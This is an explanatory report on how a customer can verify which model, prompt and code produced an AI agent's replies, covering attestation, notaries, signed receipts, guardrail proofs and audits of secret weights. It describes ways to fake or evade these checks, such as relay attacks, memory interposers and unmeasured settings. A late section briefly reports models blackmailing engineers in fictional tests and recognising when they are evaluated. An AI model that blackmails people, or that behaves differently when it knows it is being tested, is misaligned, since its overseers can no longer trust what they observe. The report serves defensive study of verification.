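| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published an advisory in July; versions before 1.16.0 are vulnerable |
| Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp | Still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues |

The version number for Contrast comes from OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), published after Sardar and colleagues had listed Contrast as still vulnerable. The security company Trail of Bits had also reviewed Meta's system extensively but didn't find the relay attacks, according to Sardar in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*.

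According to one of Cocos AI's August advisories, a simpler mistake could let its software accept a report on AMD hardware even when the field that should tie the report to the connection was empty. A client with this bug gets no benefit from any binding method.

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) goes further than the evidence by presenting the result as a possible flaw in confidential computing as a whole. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that the flaw lies in one way of connecting the report to a network session and leaves the hardware's root of trust intact. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion fits the mathematics. Sardar and colleagues themselves propose a fix that needs no new chips, in which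 the server waits until the handshake is finished and then produces a report bound to a secret that only the two sides share.

They also compare severity scores, giving their flaw 7.5 out of 10 and Fabricked 5.9, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest parts of the system. The comparison is misleading for a customer like the hospital, because TEE.fail and WireTap can make the attestation report worthless but have no score in the table. They have none because the manufacturers consider physical attacks out of scope.

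A system that signs each reply together with the model and prompt that produced it, like Duddu and He's system, depends less on the connection. A relay attack would then require the key that signs replies, and TEE.fail shows that a determined hardware owner might obtain it.

### Code that is genuine but harmful

A measurement identifies a program, but as Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". The hospital therefore still needs an auditor to read the code.

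Reading the code is realistic only if there isn't much of it. Xie and colleagues built a service that forwards requests to language models, and kept the part that handles the text to 851 lines. They planted ten violations of its security rules and asked two AI coding agents to audit it. One found eight and the other found all ten. This is encouraging for a small relay, but ten planted violations are a small test. A program that runs a model also needs an operating system, GPU drivers and a large serving engine.

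Anything the measurement leaves out can change the program's behaviour. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) suggests that incomplete measurements may be the most likely cause of failure in such systems. It draws on Trail of Bits' review of the WhatsApp design, which emphasised settings that operators can supply at start-up, such as feature flags and environment variables. If the measurement omits these settings, an operator could use one to add text to prompts or select a different chat template, and the measurement would stay the same.

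Shen and Qin cite BadAML, a 2025 attack in which the host inserted code into a protected machine's operating system through configuration tables that the start-up measurement didn't cover. In August 2026, Edgeless Systems rated a separate flaw in Contrast as critical. Contrast generated rules that were supposed to restrict which software packages a protected machine could load, but the rules didn't detect every substitution.

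Adapters create the same risk for models. If a serving program loads an adapter while running, its measurement stays the same as at start-up, even if the adapter makes the model withdraw accepted offers. The program has to refuse adapters or include them in the digest of the weights that it signs for each reply, as Duddu and He's program does.

An attacker might also take over an honest program after it starts, by sending it input that exploits a bug. In *EXIA*, Huang, Kao and colleagues propose measuring every input that enters the protected program, in order, so that a verifier can recognise anything unexpected. The overhead was 0.47% when they trained a small version of GPT-2. But the verifier has to know all the legitimate inputs in advance to calculate the expected measurement. The hospital doesn't know the pump maker's confidential price list, so an auditor would have to do this check.

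Updates make it hard to maintain a list of acceptable register values. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* explains that changing any component changes the whole value of the register that covers it. If a register covers three components and each has three acceptable versions, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 acceptable values. A hospital that keeps a short list will reject legitimate machines after routine updates, but if it lets the pump maker extend the list, the pump maker can add a version that nobody has audited. The hospital also has to remove old versions promptly when someone finds a flaw in them, or the pump maker could go back to one.

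### Trusting the manufacturer

The hospital believes a report because a chain of certificates connects the report to the manufacturer. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's system, describes a chain with three levels. AMD's root key certifies a key for each family of processors, that key certifies one for each chip, and the chip's key signs the report. Anyone who controls a key near the top could certify a chip that doesn't exist and sign a report for it with any measurement, and the hospital would see a valid report.

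AMD has little reason to do this for a pump maker, and getting caught would cost it far more than a pump order is worth. But a government might steal a key or order a manufacturer to cooperate. Gloria Z considers this risk for international agreements on AI, where the country under inspection also has physical access to the chips, and concludes that inspectors probably can't rely only on manufacturers from one country. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all headquartered in California.

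Requiring signatures from several manufacturers, as Apple does for parts of its service in Google's data centres, protects against one dishonest company. It helps much less when the same attack defeats more than one signature. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge Intel's reports, they could also present an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. Interposers work against both Intel and AMD because their memory encryption shares a weakness.

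Another remedy is to make the hardware easier to inspect, which Gloria Z regards as the biggest unsolved problem. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, and some commercial products, including Chromebooks, use open designs like these. But outsiders still can't easily confirm that a factory built the published design. A chip could also derive its identity from tiny physical irregularities left by manufacturing, so that nobody has to install a key. The processors in these attested services don't work this way.

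### Is it good enough?

Defenders and skeptics of hardware attestation mostly agree about the attacks but disagree about who the attacker is. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls the technology critical to modern cloud computing and expects it to have vulnerabilities. In a debate among blockchain developers, *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*, one participant argued that Intel's hardware still improves security if someone limits physical access to the machines. Another replied that this rules out systems anyone may join, and that relying on approved hosts "reintroduces full trust".

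As that reply shows, the central difficulty is that the hospital still has to trust whoever guards the server. Trusting a cloud company instead of the pump maker is a real gain if the cloud company has no stake in the order, but the hospital gains nothing if the pump maker guards the server itself. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, sees a similar limit for governments. A BSI spokesperson quoted by Sardar and colleagues said that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty".

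Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting only processors known to be in one. An inspector could visit the data centre and record the identities of its chips, and the hospital would then refuse reports from any other chip. A key from a second-hand server would be useless, because its certificate belongs to a chip that isn't on the list. Several blockchain projects are already introducing such checks. These checks don't protect against data centre staff who tamper with a listed machine after the visit, and somebody has to keep the list accurate. Sardar and colleagues ask how an ordinary client can learn which chip identities are legitimate, and there doesn't seem to be a standard answer yet.

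For a commercial order, a report from a listed processor at a large cloud company is probably strong evidence, provided the hospital also checks the firmware version and an auditor has read the program. To fake such a report, the pump maker would need a corrupt insider or a new software attack, and would risk its reputation for one sale. A report from the pump maker's own server is much weaker evidence, so the hospital should then also have an auditor rerun the replies that make or accept offers. A rerun doesn't depend on a chip's signature, so a stolen key wouldn't help the pump maker pass it.

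## Verifying an agent whose model runs at another company

A company that wants a leading closed model usually has to call it over the internet. Suppose the pump maker switches its agent from `deepseek-flash` to Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic hosts. The pump maker still writes the prompt and the surrounding code, but the weights are now at Anthropic, which has no contract with the hospital.

The pump maker could run its own program on trusted hardware. As in Duddu and He's system, the measured program would sign a digest of the prompt, the hospital's messages and the reply, but it would send the request to Anthropic instead of running the model itself. The measurement covers only the pump maker's program, so it would be the same whether Anthropic used Opus 5.5, used a smaller model, or added its own instructions.

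Even the evidence about the request is reliable only if the measured program itself makes the encrypted connection and checks the server's certificate. Agent software often reads the provider's address from a setting. If the measurement leaves out that setting, the pump maker could point the program at a server in its own office, where any model or employee could write the answers.

### Proving that the provider sent the reply

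*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get this evidence without trusted hardware at the pump maker or any change at the provider. It cites cases in which developers impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain, and it treats the company that runs the agent's code as the party most likely to cheat.

A recording of the connection wouldn't be enough because, as with *OpenPcc*, the pump maker shares the session keys and could write the other half itself. Grigor and colleagues therefore use TLSNotary, a protocol that brings in a third party called a notary:

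1. The pump maker and the notary jointly open the connection to Anthropic. Neither can complete it alone, and Anthropic doesn't have to change anything.
2. The pump maker sends its request and reads the reply. The notary handles only encrypted data, so it doesn't learn the text or even which server is at the other end.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange, which the pump maker can't alter afterwards.
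4. The pump maker shows the exchange to the hospital and can black out parts of it, such as its account key.
5. The hospital checks the notary's signature and Anthropic's certificate. It then checks that the request fits the agent's published description and that the message it received is the one in Anthropic's reply.

That description, the Agent Identity Document, lists the model's name, the server's address, the notary's public key, and digests of the routines that build requests and read replies. The agent's ID is a digest of the whole document, so changing any entry changes the ID.

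The design lets an operator black out its prompt as a trade secret. The hospital should let the operator black out only the account key, because any other hidden text could contain another instruction.

Grigor and colleagues measured the delay with 500-byte messages and replies of about 1 KB. They also tried relaying the traffic through trusted hardware.

| Model | Direct | Relay on trusted hardware | Notary, first message | Notary, 32nd message |
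|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Ministral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |

The delay grows with each message because each request resends the entire conversation. Grigor and colleagues say the overhead is typically less than threefold, but it exceeded threefold by the 32nd message for four of the five models. A hospital negotiating an order can easily wait nine seconds. Size limits are a bigger problem. The public notary they tested accepted 4 KB of upload per session, while a prompt and conversation of 2,400 tokens would take roughly 10 KB. The notaries they ran themselves accepted 64 KB.

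The pump maker shouldn't run the notary, because a notary that colludes with it can sign a conversation that never happened. The hospital could run it, since the notary never sees the text. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can request many replies and show only the one it likes. The hospital could help limit this by allowing one session per reply. It could also put a nonce in each message so that an old proof can't be reused.

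The method assumes that every outside service, including the model provider, behaves as specified. The hospital therefore gets good evidence that Anthropic's server sent these words in answer to this request, but no evidence of which weights produced them.

### Receipts signed by the provider or a gateway

No notary would be necessary if Anthropic signed its replies. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a format for such receipts that fits existing interfaces. The signer can be the provider or a gateway, a server that forwards requests on the way. In slightly simplified form, the signature covers two digests:

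request digest = SHA-256(R, nonce) and output digest = SHA-256(O)

Here R is the request in a standard layout and O is the complete response. Many services send a reply in pieces as the model writes it. In that case, the output digest is the last value of a chain:

cᵢ = SHA-256(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ digest of piece i)

The starting value c₀ depends on the request. Dropping, swapping or editing a piece changes the final value, so nobody can shorten a reply and keep a valid receipt.

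Gateways sometimes rewrite requests for legitimate reasons, such as filling in default settings. In Guan's design, each gateway signs a further receipt that links the request's digest before the change to its digest afterward. The hospital would learn which gateway changed the request, but might see only the two digests and a short label for the type of change. A gateway that inserted the $2 million line could still issue a valid receipt for it, so the hospital should accept a rewritten request only if it can recompute the result.

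The pump maker, as the customer, chooses how much of the request the digest covers. In some interfaces the system prompt is a separate field, which the pump maker could leave out. The digest also covers this choice, so the hospital can insist on a receipt for the full request. The hospital should also supply the nonce.

In Guan's prototype, checking a receipt took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the scenario. All the tests ran on one computer with a simulated provider, so they show that the cryptography is fast but not how the system would perform at a real provider.

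Guan also lists what a valid receipt does not prove:

- that the answer is true
- that there were no hidden prompts, hidden document searches or hidden policy systems
- that particular weights or hardware produced the answer
- that the customer can see every intermediate version of a rewritten output
- that an accepted rewriting of the output was correct, reasonable or minimal

Guan adds that the receipts don't replace trusted hardware or tests of a model's outputs. If the signer is dishonest, a receipt proves only that the signer made the statement.

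*Notarized Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent's actions. If the pump maker's agent booked a delivery, the haulier's system would sign a receipt containing digests of the request and its result. The receipt is encrypted for the agent's owner, so the hospital would again depend on the pump maker to hand it over.

### A router that cannot change requests

Many companies reach several model providers through one router, which decrypts every request and reply before passing it on. A dishonest router operator could change a price in an offer or send the request to a cheaper model.

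Xie and colleagues designed their small forwarding service to prevent this. The encrypted connection from the agent ends inside a trusted execution environment. A program on the customer's machine checks the measurement first and sends nothing if the check fails. The measured code then forwards the request and the reply without changing a byte. The router's owner still chooses the account and provider, but only from destinations fixed in the measured code. In one test, the owner's software specified a different model from the one in the request, and the request still went out unchanged.

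Amazon's Nitro hardware signs the measurement, the customer's nonce and a digest of the connection's certificate, but not individual replies. The pump maker can therefore confirm for itself that the router is faithful, but it has no receipt to forward to the hospital. Xie and colleagues suggest adding receipts for customers who need them.

For small requests, the service added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 for the same software without the protection. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds, and a 4 MB request took 183 milliseconds. None of this is noticeable next to a model call of about a second.

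Xie and colleagues assume the provider and its model are honest. The router identifies the provider by its web certificate, as a browser would, so a wrongly issued certificate could let an impostor pass as the provider. The router's owner can still see the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces of a reply, and earlier research has reconstructed text from such traces.

### One reply through three companies

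The pump maker's agent might run on attested hardware and reach Anthropic through such a router. The hospital receives the message "We accept your offer of $3 million" and wants to know what produced it.

| Link | Who vouches for it | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Agent code | The maker of the pump maker's processor | The program built the request from the disclosed prompt and the hospital's messages, sent it only to an approved router, and passed on the reply |
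| Router | Amazon | The router carried the request to a server with Anthropic's certificate and returned the reply, both unchanged |
| Model provider | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the reply, and Anthropic added no undisclosed instructions |

The hospital never contacts the router. But the agent's measured code sends nothing until it has checked the router's report, so an auditor who has read that code knows the check took place. The router could check reports from Anthropic's servers in the same way, but those servers don't issue any, so no measurement supports the last claim.

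*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes a way to audit bills that would make the handovers harder to dispute. Each time a broker passes a request to a provider, both companies sign the handover. The customer also signs a policy listing the permitted providers and the digests of the permitted models. With a closed model, though, the hospital would have to trust the provider about which weights a digest represents.

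The chain supports the full conclusion only if all the claims are true. If A, R and M are the claims about the agent, the router and the model, then

P(A and R and M) ≤ min{P(A), P(R), P(M)}

Suppose the hospital is 99.9% sure of the agent code, 99.9% sure of the router and 95% sure of Anthropic's claim. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is 94.8%. Perfect hardware at the first two links would raise it only to 95%. Similarly, Grigor and colleagues prove that their system's combined proof resists only those attackers that every individual proof resists.

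The chain is strong evidence about the pump maker's prompt, which is the hospital's main concern, because Anthropic gains nothing from the pump order and has no apparent reason to add a line about $2 million. For the weights, the chain is no better than Anthropic's word, and Anthropic might send a request to another model because of its safety rules, as it openly does with Fable 5. The chain would be much weaker evidence if the pump maker owned the provider.

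### What a returned model name is worth

Responses from hosted models usually include the model's name, but the pump maker could edit the name before showing the response to the hospital. A notary's proof or a signed receipt prevents this, so the hospital sees the name the provider stated.

OpenAI has also returned a more detailed identifier, `system_fingerprint`, meant to show which configuration handled a request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these values between March and May 2026. They sent one fixed prompt, with the same settings, to six model names. Requests to each name returned between 37 and 223 different values, and the most common value never made up more than 18.8% of the total. The values varied even for the dated names, which OpenAI presents as fixed versions.

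This doesn't show that OpenAI was changing the weights. New chips or serving software could also change the value, and OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the value represents. The values did carry some information. Of the 129 seen under `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, 121 also appeared under plain `gpt-4o`, which fits OpenAI's statement that the plain name pointed to that version. But a hospital that saw a new value couldn't tell whether it came from routine maintenance or a new model. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API doesn't include it.

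Other providers return only part of this information. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) compared the documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenRouter as of April 2026. Some reported which model answered after a fallback, and others reported the service tier, but none offered a record of one answer's full route that a customer could pass on to others.

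No major provider appears to sign its model names. In March, meawoppl argued in *Sign your outputs* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could start immediately, since signing needs only standard cryptography. As of August, Flores knew of no provider that signed its responses (*The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, 2026). In November, Anthropic wrote that users could not check whether a response came from the model the developer claims. The cryptographic proof it proposes as a remedy is still a prototype.

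Flores has drafted an internet standard for such signatures. Each signature would cover the model's name, the provider, the time and the exact text of the reply, but not the request. Leaving out the request would make the signature of little help to the hospital, because models will usually repeat a sentence when asked. The pump maker could tell Claude to write "We never withdraw an accepted offer" and receive a genuine signature for it.

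A smaller service, EigenAI, does sign the request. According to EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*, the signature covers a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output, joined without separators. The signature therefore seems not to fix where the prompt ends and the output begins. If the prompt ends with "We guarantee delivery by March." and the model answers "Thank you.", the pump maker could move the guarantee to the start of the output without changing the signed string. Signing the length of each part would prevent this, and Flores's draft signs the length of the reply.

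A provider can also sign a false model name, and the signature will still be valid. Flores argues that signing is worthwhile anyway because a provider can deny making an unsigned claim but not a signed one. If an employee or a later audit revealed that another model had answered, the hospital could use the signed receipt as evidence against the provider.

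## What a verified identity reveals when the weights stay secret

Suppose the hospital has perfect evidence that one file of weights, with a known digest, produced every reply under the disclosed prompt. If the weights are secret, the hospital knows only that the same file ran each time, not whether the model withdraws accepted offers.

*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of ways to identify AI agents, objects that current credentials authenticate a container, such as a token or certificate, rather than the weights and prompt that produce the agent's behaviour. An attested digest covers the weights and the prompt, but much of the objection still applies. Protected hardware runs whatever program its owner loads, and the same weights act differently under another prompt or after another conversation. A stranger can also use a document to trick the agent into following their instructions, and every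 digest will still match.

The hospital could want to know three things about an agent:

- **Identity:** which file ran.
- **Content:** what is in the file, and whether others can read it or run it themselves.
- **Behaviour:** what the agent does on the inputs that matter to the hospital.

A digest establishes only identity. A signed reply adds one observation of behaviour, but with random sampling the model could have replied differently. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that the signature ties this outcome to this attested machine state and doesn't show that the model would answer the same way again.

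### What a stranger can predict

With open weights and a known prompt, the hospital can run its own copy of the agent before contacting the pump maker. It can test the situation it fears, in which the agent has accepted $3 million and another buyer offers more, 1,000 times. If the agent never withdraws, the hospital can be 95% confident that the withdrawal rate in that situation is below 0.3%. It can also change the price, the wording or the rival bid and repeat the test.

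If the weights are secret and the hospital has only an attested digest, it has to rely on records. If 200 earlier orders ran under the same weights and prompt and none ended in a withdrawal, the same calculation gives a withdrawal rate below about 1.5%. That figure applies to orders like the earlier ones, so if those were all under $50,000, it is little evidence about a $3 million order. The hospital could get better evidence if the developer rented out the model and attested the same digest to every customer, because the hospital could then run its own 1,000 trials without seeing the weights.

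If the hospital has only a model name, it can run the same trials on whatever the provider serves under that name. But the weights it tests may differ from the ones it deals with later, as they would have for anyone who tested `deepseek-flash` just before October 17.

| What the hospital has | Identity | Content | Behaviour it can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, known prompt | Verified if the operator attests the digests | Open to reading and rerunning | Any situation it can write down |
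| Secret weights, attested digest | Verified as unchanged | Hidden | Situations like those already on record for that digest |
| Secret weights, name only | Claimed | Hidden | The same, if nobody has changed the model behind the name |

### Why readable weights are not like readable code

In an ordinary program, an auditor can find the line that cancels an order and work out what has to happen before it runs. A model's weights contain no such line, because a decision such as withdrawing an offer results from billions of multiplications, most of which also serve other purposes.

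Researchers have recently become much better at interpreting a model's neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the new view a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job, but two other papers support it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model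 can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with features extracted by training a second model.

This gives open weights an advantage over a digest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden. If the pump maker had fine-tuned a DeepSeek model and published the resulting weights, the hospital's auditor could try the same comparison.

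Knowing what each neuron responds to isn't enough to predict what the model will do. For example, finding a neuron that detects cancelled orders doesn't show when the model will cancel one. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models' mechanisms completely, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has shifted substantially towards work that can help safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neither change shows that full understanding is impossible, but for now the hospital would learn more about withdrawals by running open weights than by reading them.

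### Attaching test results to a digest

The best reply to the objection is that a digest can be linked to evidence about behaviour. Someone tests the secret weights, and a signed statement links the test results to the digest. Anyone who later encounters an agent with that digest can look up the results. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) calls for something similar, "capability attestation", arguing that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware isn't enough.

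Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to do this when the developer won't show anyone the weights and the auditor won't show the developer the test:

1. The developer and the auditor each check the protected machine's attestation. The developer then sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions.
2. The machine decrypts both, runs the test in a sandbox and produces one overall result. It signs a statement linking the digests of the model and the test to that result, and publishes it in a public log.
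3. When a user later wants to talk to the model, a fresh machine fetches the statement, loads the weights and computes their digest. If the digest differs from the audited one, the machine shuts down.
4. Otherwise it answers, and signs a statement linking the model, the user's prompt, the answer and the audit result.

The prototype ran a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), a news summarisation task, and ToxicChat (which includes attempts to provoke toxic answers).

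| | Protected machine | Same 4-bit model, ordinary CPU | 16-bit model, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By these prices, the protected machine cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give a figure of 21.7, but that matches the ordinary CPU's price, which leaves out the cost of protection. Most of the difference comes from running a language model without a GPU. They expect a version on protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference.

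The design has an optional step that weakens the evidence. If the full model doesn't fit on the protected machine, the machine can make a smaller, quantized copy, sign a statement proving that the copy came from the original, and audit the copy. The developer can then deploy the original and present the audit as a valid approximation, even though nobody has tested the deployed file. In the prototype, the 4-bit and 16-bit versions differed by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU, although part of that gap may come from different context lengths. The hospital should ask for an audit of the deployed file.

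Users must also trust Amazon, which makes the hardware and signs the statements. The developer could repeat the audit on several manufacturers' machines and let users choose which signature to believe. But a flaw in any of those machines could then leak the weights and the test questions.

### Properties as statements about an operation

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, generalise the idea to training and data preparation as well as testing, and run it on protected GPUs. In their terms, a property is a relationship between an operation, its inputs and its outputs. For a test, the property is

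metric = Eval(M, M_tok, D)

where M is the model, M_tok is its tokenizer and D is the set of test questions. The protected machine signs the digests of all three and of the resulting score, along with the GPU's own attestation. The claim is therefore quite narrow. It says that this model got this score on these questions, and a reader has to decide whether the questions matter.

A verifier can link statements that contain the same digest. For example, it could link a statement that fine-tuning on a certain dataset produced model M to statements that M scored 96% on a test and that M generated a particular reply. For conversations, PAL\*M also includes a digest of the earlier questions and answers, so an operator can't present a reply as part of a different conversation.

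Large datasets need a special kind of digest. They often stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could alter a record between the check and its use, and training programs read them in random order. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it and multiplies the results:

digest of D = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n)

Here dᵢ is the i-th record, h is a hash function that returns a large number, and the multiplication is modulo a 2,048-bit prime. The records can be read in any order without changing the digest, because a product is the same in any order. Swapping two records' positions changes the digest, because each record is hashed together with its position.

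On an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100, the extra work took 0.9% to 2.5% of the total time for an MMLU test with the questions in memory, and 7.7% to 11.2% with the questions on disk. Fine-tuning took at most 2.3% extra. A single answer from Llama 3.1 8B took 43 seconds instead of 15 because the program hashed the whole model first, but over a session of 50 prompts the extra work fell to 11.4% of the total time. These figures compare PAL\*M with the same protected machine without the measurements, so they can't be compared with the 48-fold overhead in *Attestable Audits*. They suggest that GPUs have removed most of the overhead, at least for the models tested, which had 4 to 8 billion parameters.

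Chantasantitam and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks models of security protocols, to confirm that a dishonest host can't forge or replay a result. They exclude physical attacks such as memory interposers, so a pump maker that owned the server might still be able to fake its agent's scores.

### Attesting a public part around a private agent

The hospital may not need to predict the model's behavior if it can read the code of a program that filters what the model says and does. Developers call such a program a guardrail. It checks each statement or action beforehand and can block it.

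*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for proving that a guardrail ran. An open-source wrapper program containing the guardrail starts on protected hardware, which measures it. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent, including its prompt, and relays every message. For each reply, the hardware signs the wrapper's measurement and a digest of the user's message and the reply. This shows the user that the guardrail checked the reply without revealing anything about the agent.

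The researchers tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and GPT-5.1, accessed over the internet. The guarded agent took 25% to 38% longer than it did on an ordinary server. Signing took another 0.1 seconds, and checking a signature took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one, but still only $0.19 an hour. When the researchers altered the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the reply, verification failed every time.

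Jin and colleagues warn that none of this amounts to "proof of safety". Guardrails make mistakes. In their experiments, Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its alarms were false. A dishonest developer can also download the same open-source guardrail and try different wordings in private until a harmful one gets through. The wrapper could also have a bug that lets the unmeasured agent bypass the guardrail, for example by running its own commands. To reduce that risk, Jin and colleagues suggest that the private part contain only prompts and no executable code.

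The experiment had a further gap. Llama Guard 3 itself ran at an outside provider, so the signature didn't cover its weights.

The hospital could avoid most of these problems by using a plain rule instead of a classifier. If the two companies' agents exchanged offers as forms with fields for price and status, a few lines of code could record every accepted offer and block withdrawals. An auditor could read that code, and the rule would hold whichever model filled in the form. It wouldn't stop the pump maker's staff from cancelling by email, so the contract would need a clause stating that only messages sent through the program count.

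A related design, AEGIS, also focuses on the model's actions rather than the model itself. According to *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), it attests whether each agent on a computing cluster acts within limits derived from its authorised job.

### How far the results carry

A signed test result is useful to the hospital only if the test covers the behaviour it cares about. A high MMLU score is almost no evidence about whether accepted offers will be withdrawn. A better audit would stage realistic purchases. If 500 of them produced no withdrawal, the hospital could be 95% confident that the withdrawal rate across similar purchases is below 0.6%. Such a test can still miss behaviour triggered only by a rare input, such as one particular order number.

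The system prompt matters as much as the test questions. Schnabl and colleagues ran ToxicChat with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and an instruction to respond to the user. The pump maker's agent has different instructions and a reason to bargain hard, so a good result under the generic prompt may not apply to it. The auditor should test the weights with the pump maker's prompt and have the machine sign the result together with the digests of the weights and the prompt.

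A model can also be less reliable than a good test score suggests. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june* summarises research on models that had blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios. Training on similar scenarios reduced blackmail in those scenarios but didn't reduce misbehaviour on audits the training hadn't covered. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, discusses Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness (a model's awareness that it is being tested) in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

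*Attestable Audits* allows the test questions to stay secret, which makes it harder to train a model for them. But then the hospital can't judge whether the questions are good and has to trust the auditor's choice. A reasonable compromise might be to publish the type of test and a few examples while keeping the actual questions secret.

Even a well-chosen audit stops applying when the model changes, because no signed result refers to the new model's digest. *AI Identity* describes a proposal to write a digest of the model's parameters into the agent's identity document, so that any modification voids the identity. Harmless updates void it too, which seems harsh, because the digest can't distinguish them from harmful ones. But more training can undo what a test measured. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made a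 model behave worse in closely related settings, and that this effect tended to disappear after the model's later training in reasoning.

A statement like those PAL\*M produces could show that new weights were made by fine-tuning audited ones on a named dataset. That would help an auditor decide what to retest, but the auditor would still need to run those tests. Rerunning a test can be quick. PAL\*M's full MMLU runs took under 15 minutes for each of its small models, though a few hundred staged negotiations with a large model would take longer.

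Changing the prompt can also make an audit result out of date. If the pump maker adds "offers above $2 million are not binding" to the prompt, the digest of the weights stays the same, but the audit no longer applies to the agent. The hospital and the pump maker could therefore agree that offers count only if they come from an audited pair of weights and prompt. With a hosted model, the pump maker may be unable to keep to that agreement, because the provider can replace the weights before anyone has tested the new ones.

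## When verification can support conditional cooperation

The hospital wants to check the pump maker's agent so that its own agent can pay in advance if the check passes and refuse if it fails. The pump maker can apply a similar rule to the hospital's agent. With both rules in place, the companies can make a deal that neither would otherwise risk, but only if neither can profit by swapping in a different agent.

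### A game in which both sides gain by cheating

Suppose the hospital and the pump maker each make one decision without knowing the other's. The hospital can pay in advance (cooperate) or keep its money (defect). The pump maker can reserve the pumps for the hospital (cooperate) or sell them to a higher bidder (defect). In each cell, the hospital's payoff comes first.

| | Pump maker cooperates | Pump maker defects |
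|---|---|---|
| Hospital cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Hospital defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, meaning that the companies play only once, so neither has to fear retaliation in a later deal. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other side cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't, so both companies defect and earn 1.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, replaces the two decisions with two programs. Each player submits a program to a shared computer, which lets each program read the other's text and then runs both. If both submit the program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, each earns 3. If the pump maker submits anything else, the texts differ, the hospital's program defects, and the pump maker earns at most 1. With p₁ and p₂ for the two programs and U₁ for the first player's payoff, the condition is

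U₁(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₁(p₁′, p₂) for every other program p₁′

and the same for the second player. A pair of programs that meets both conditions is a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect meet them as well, so readable source code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

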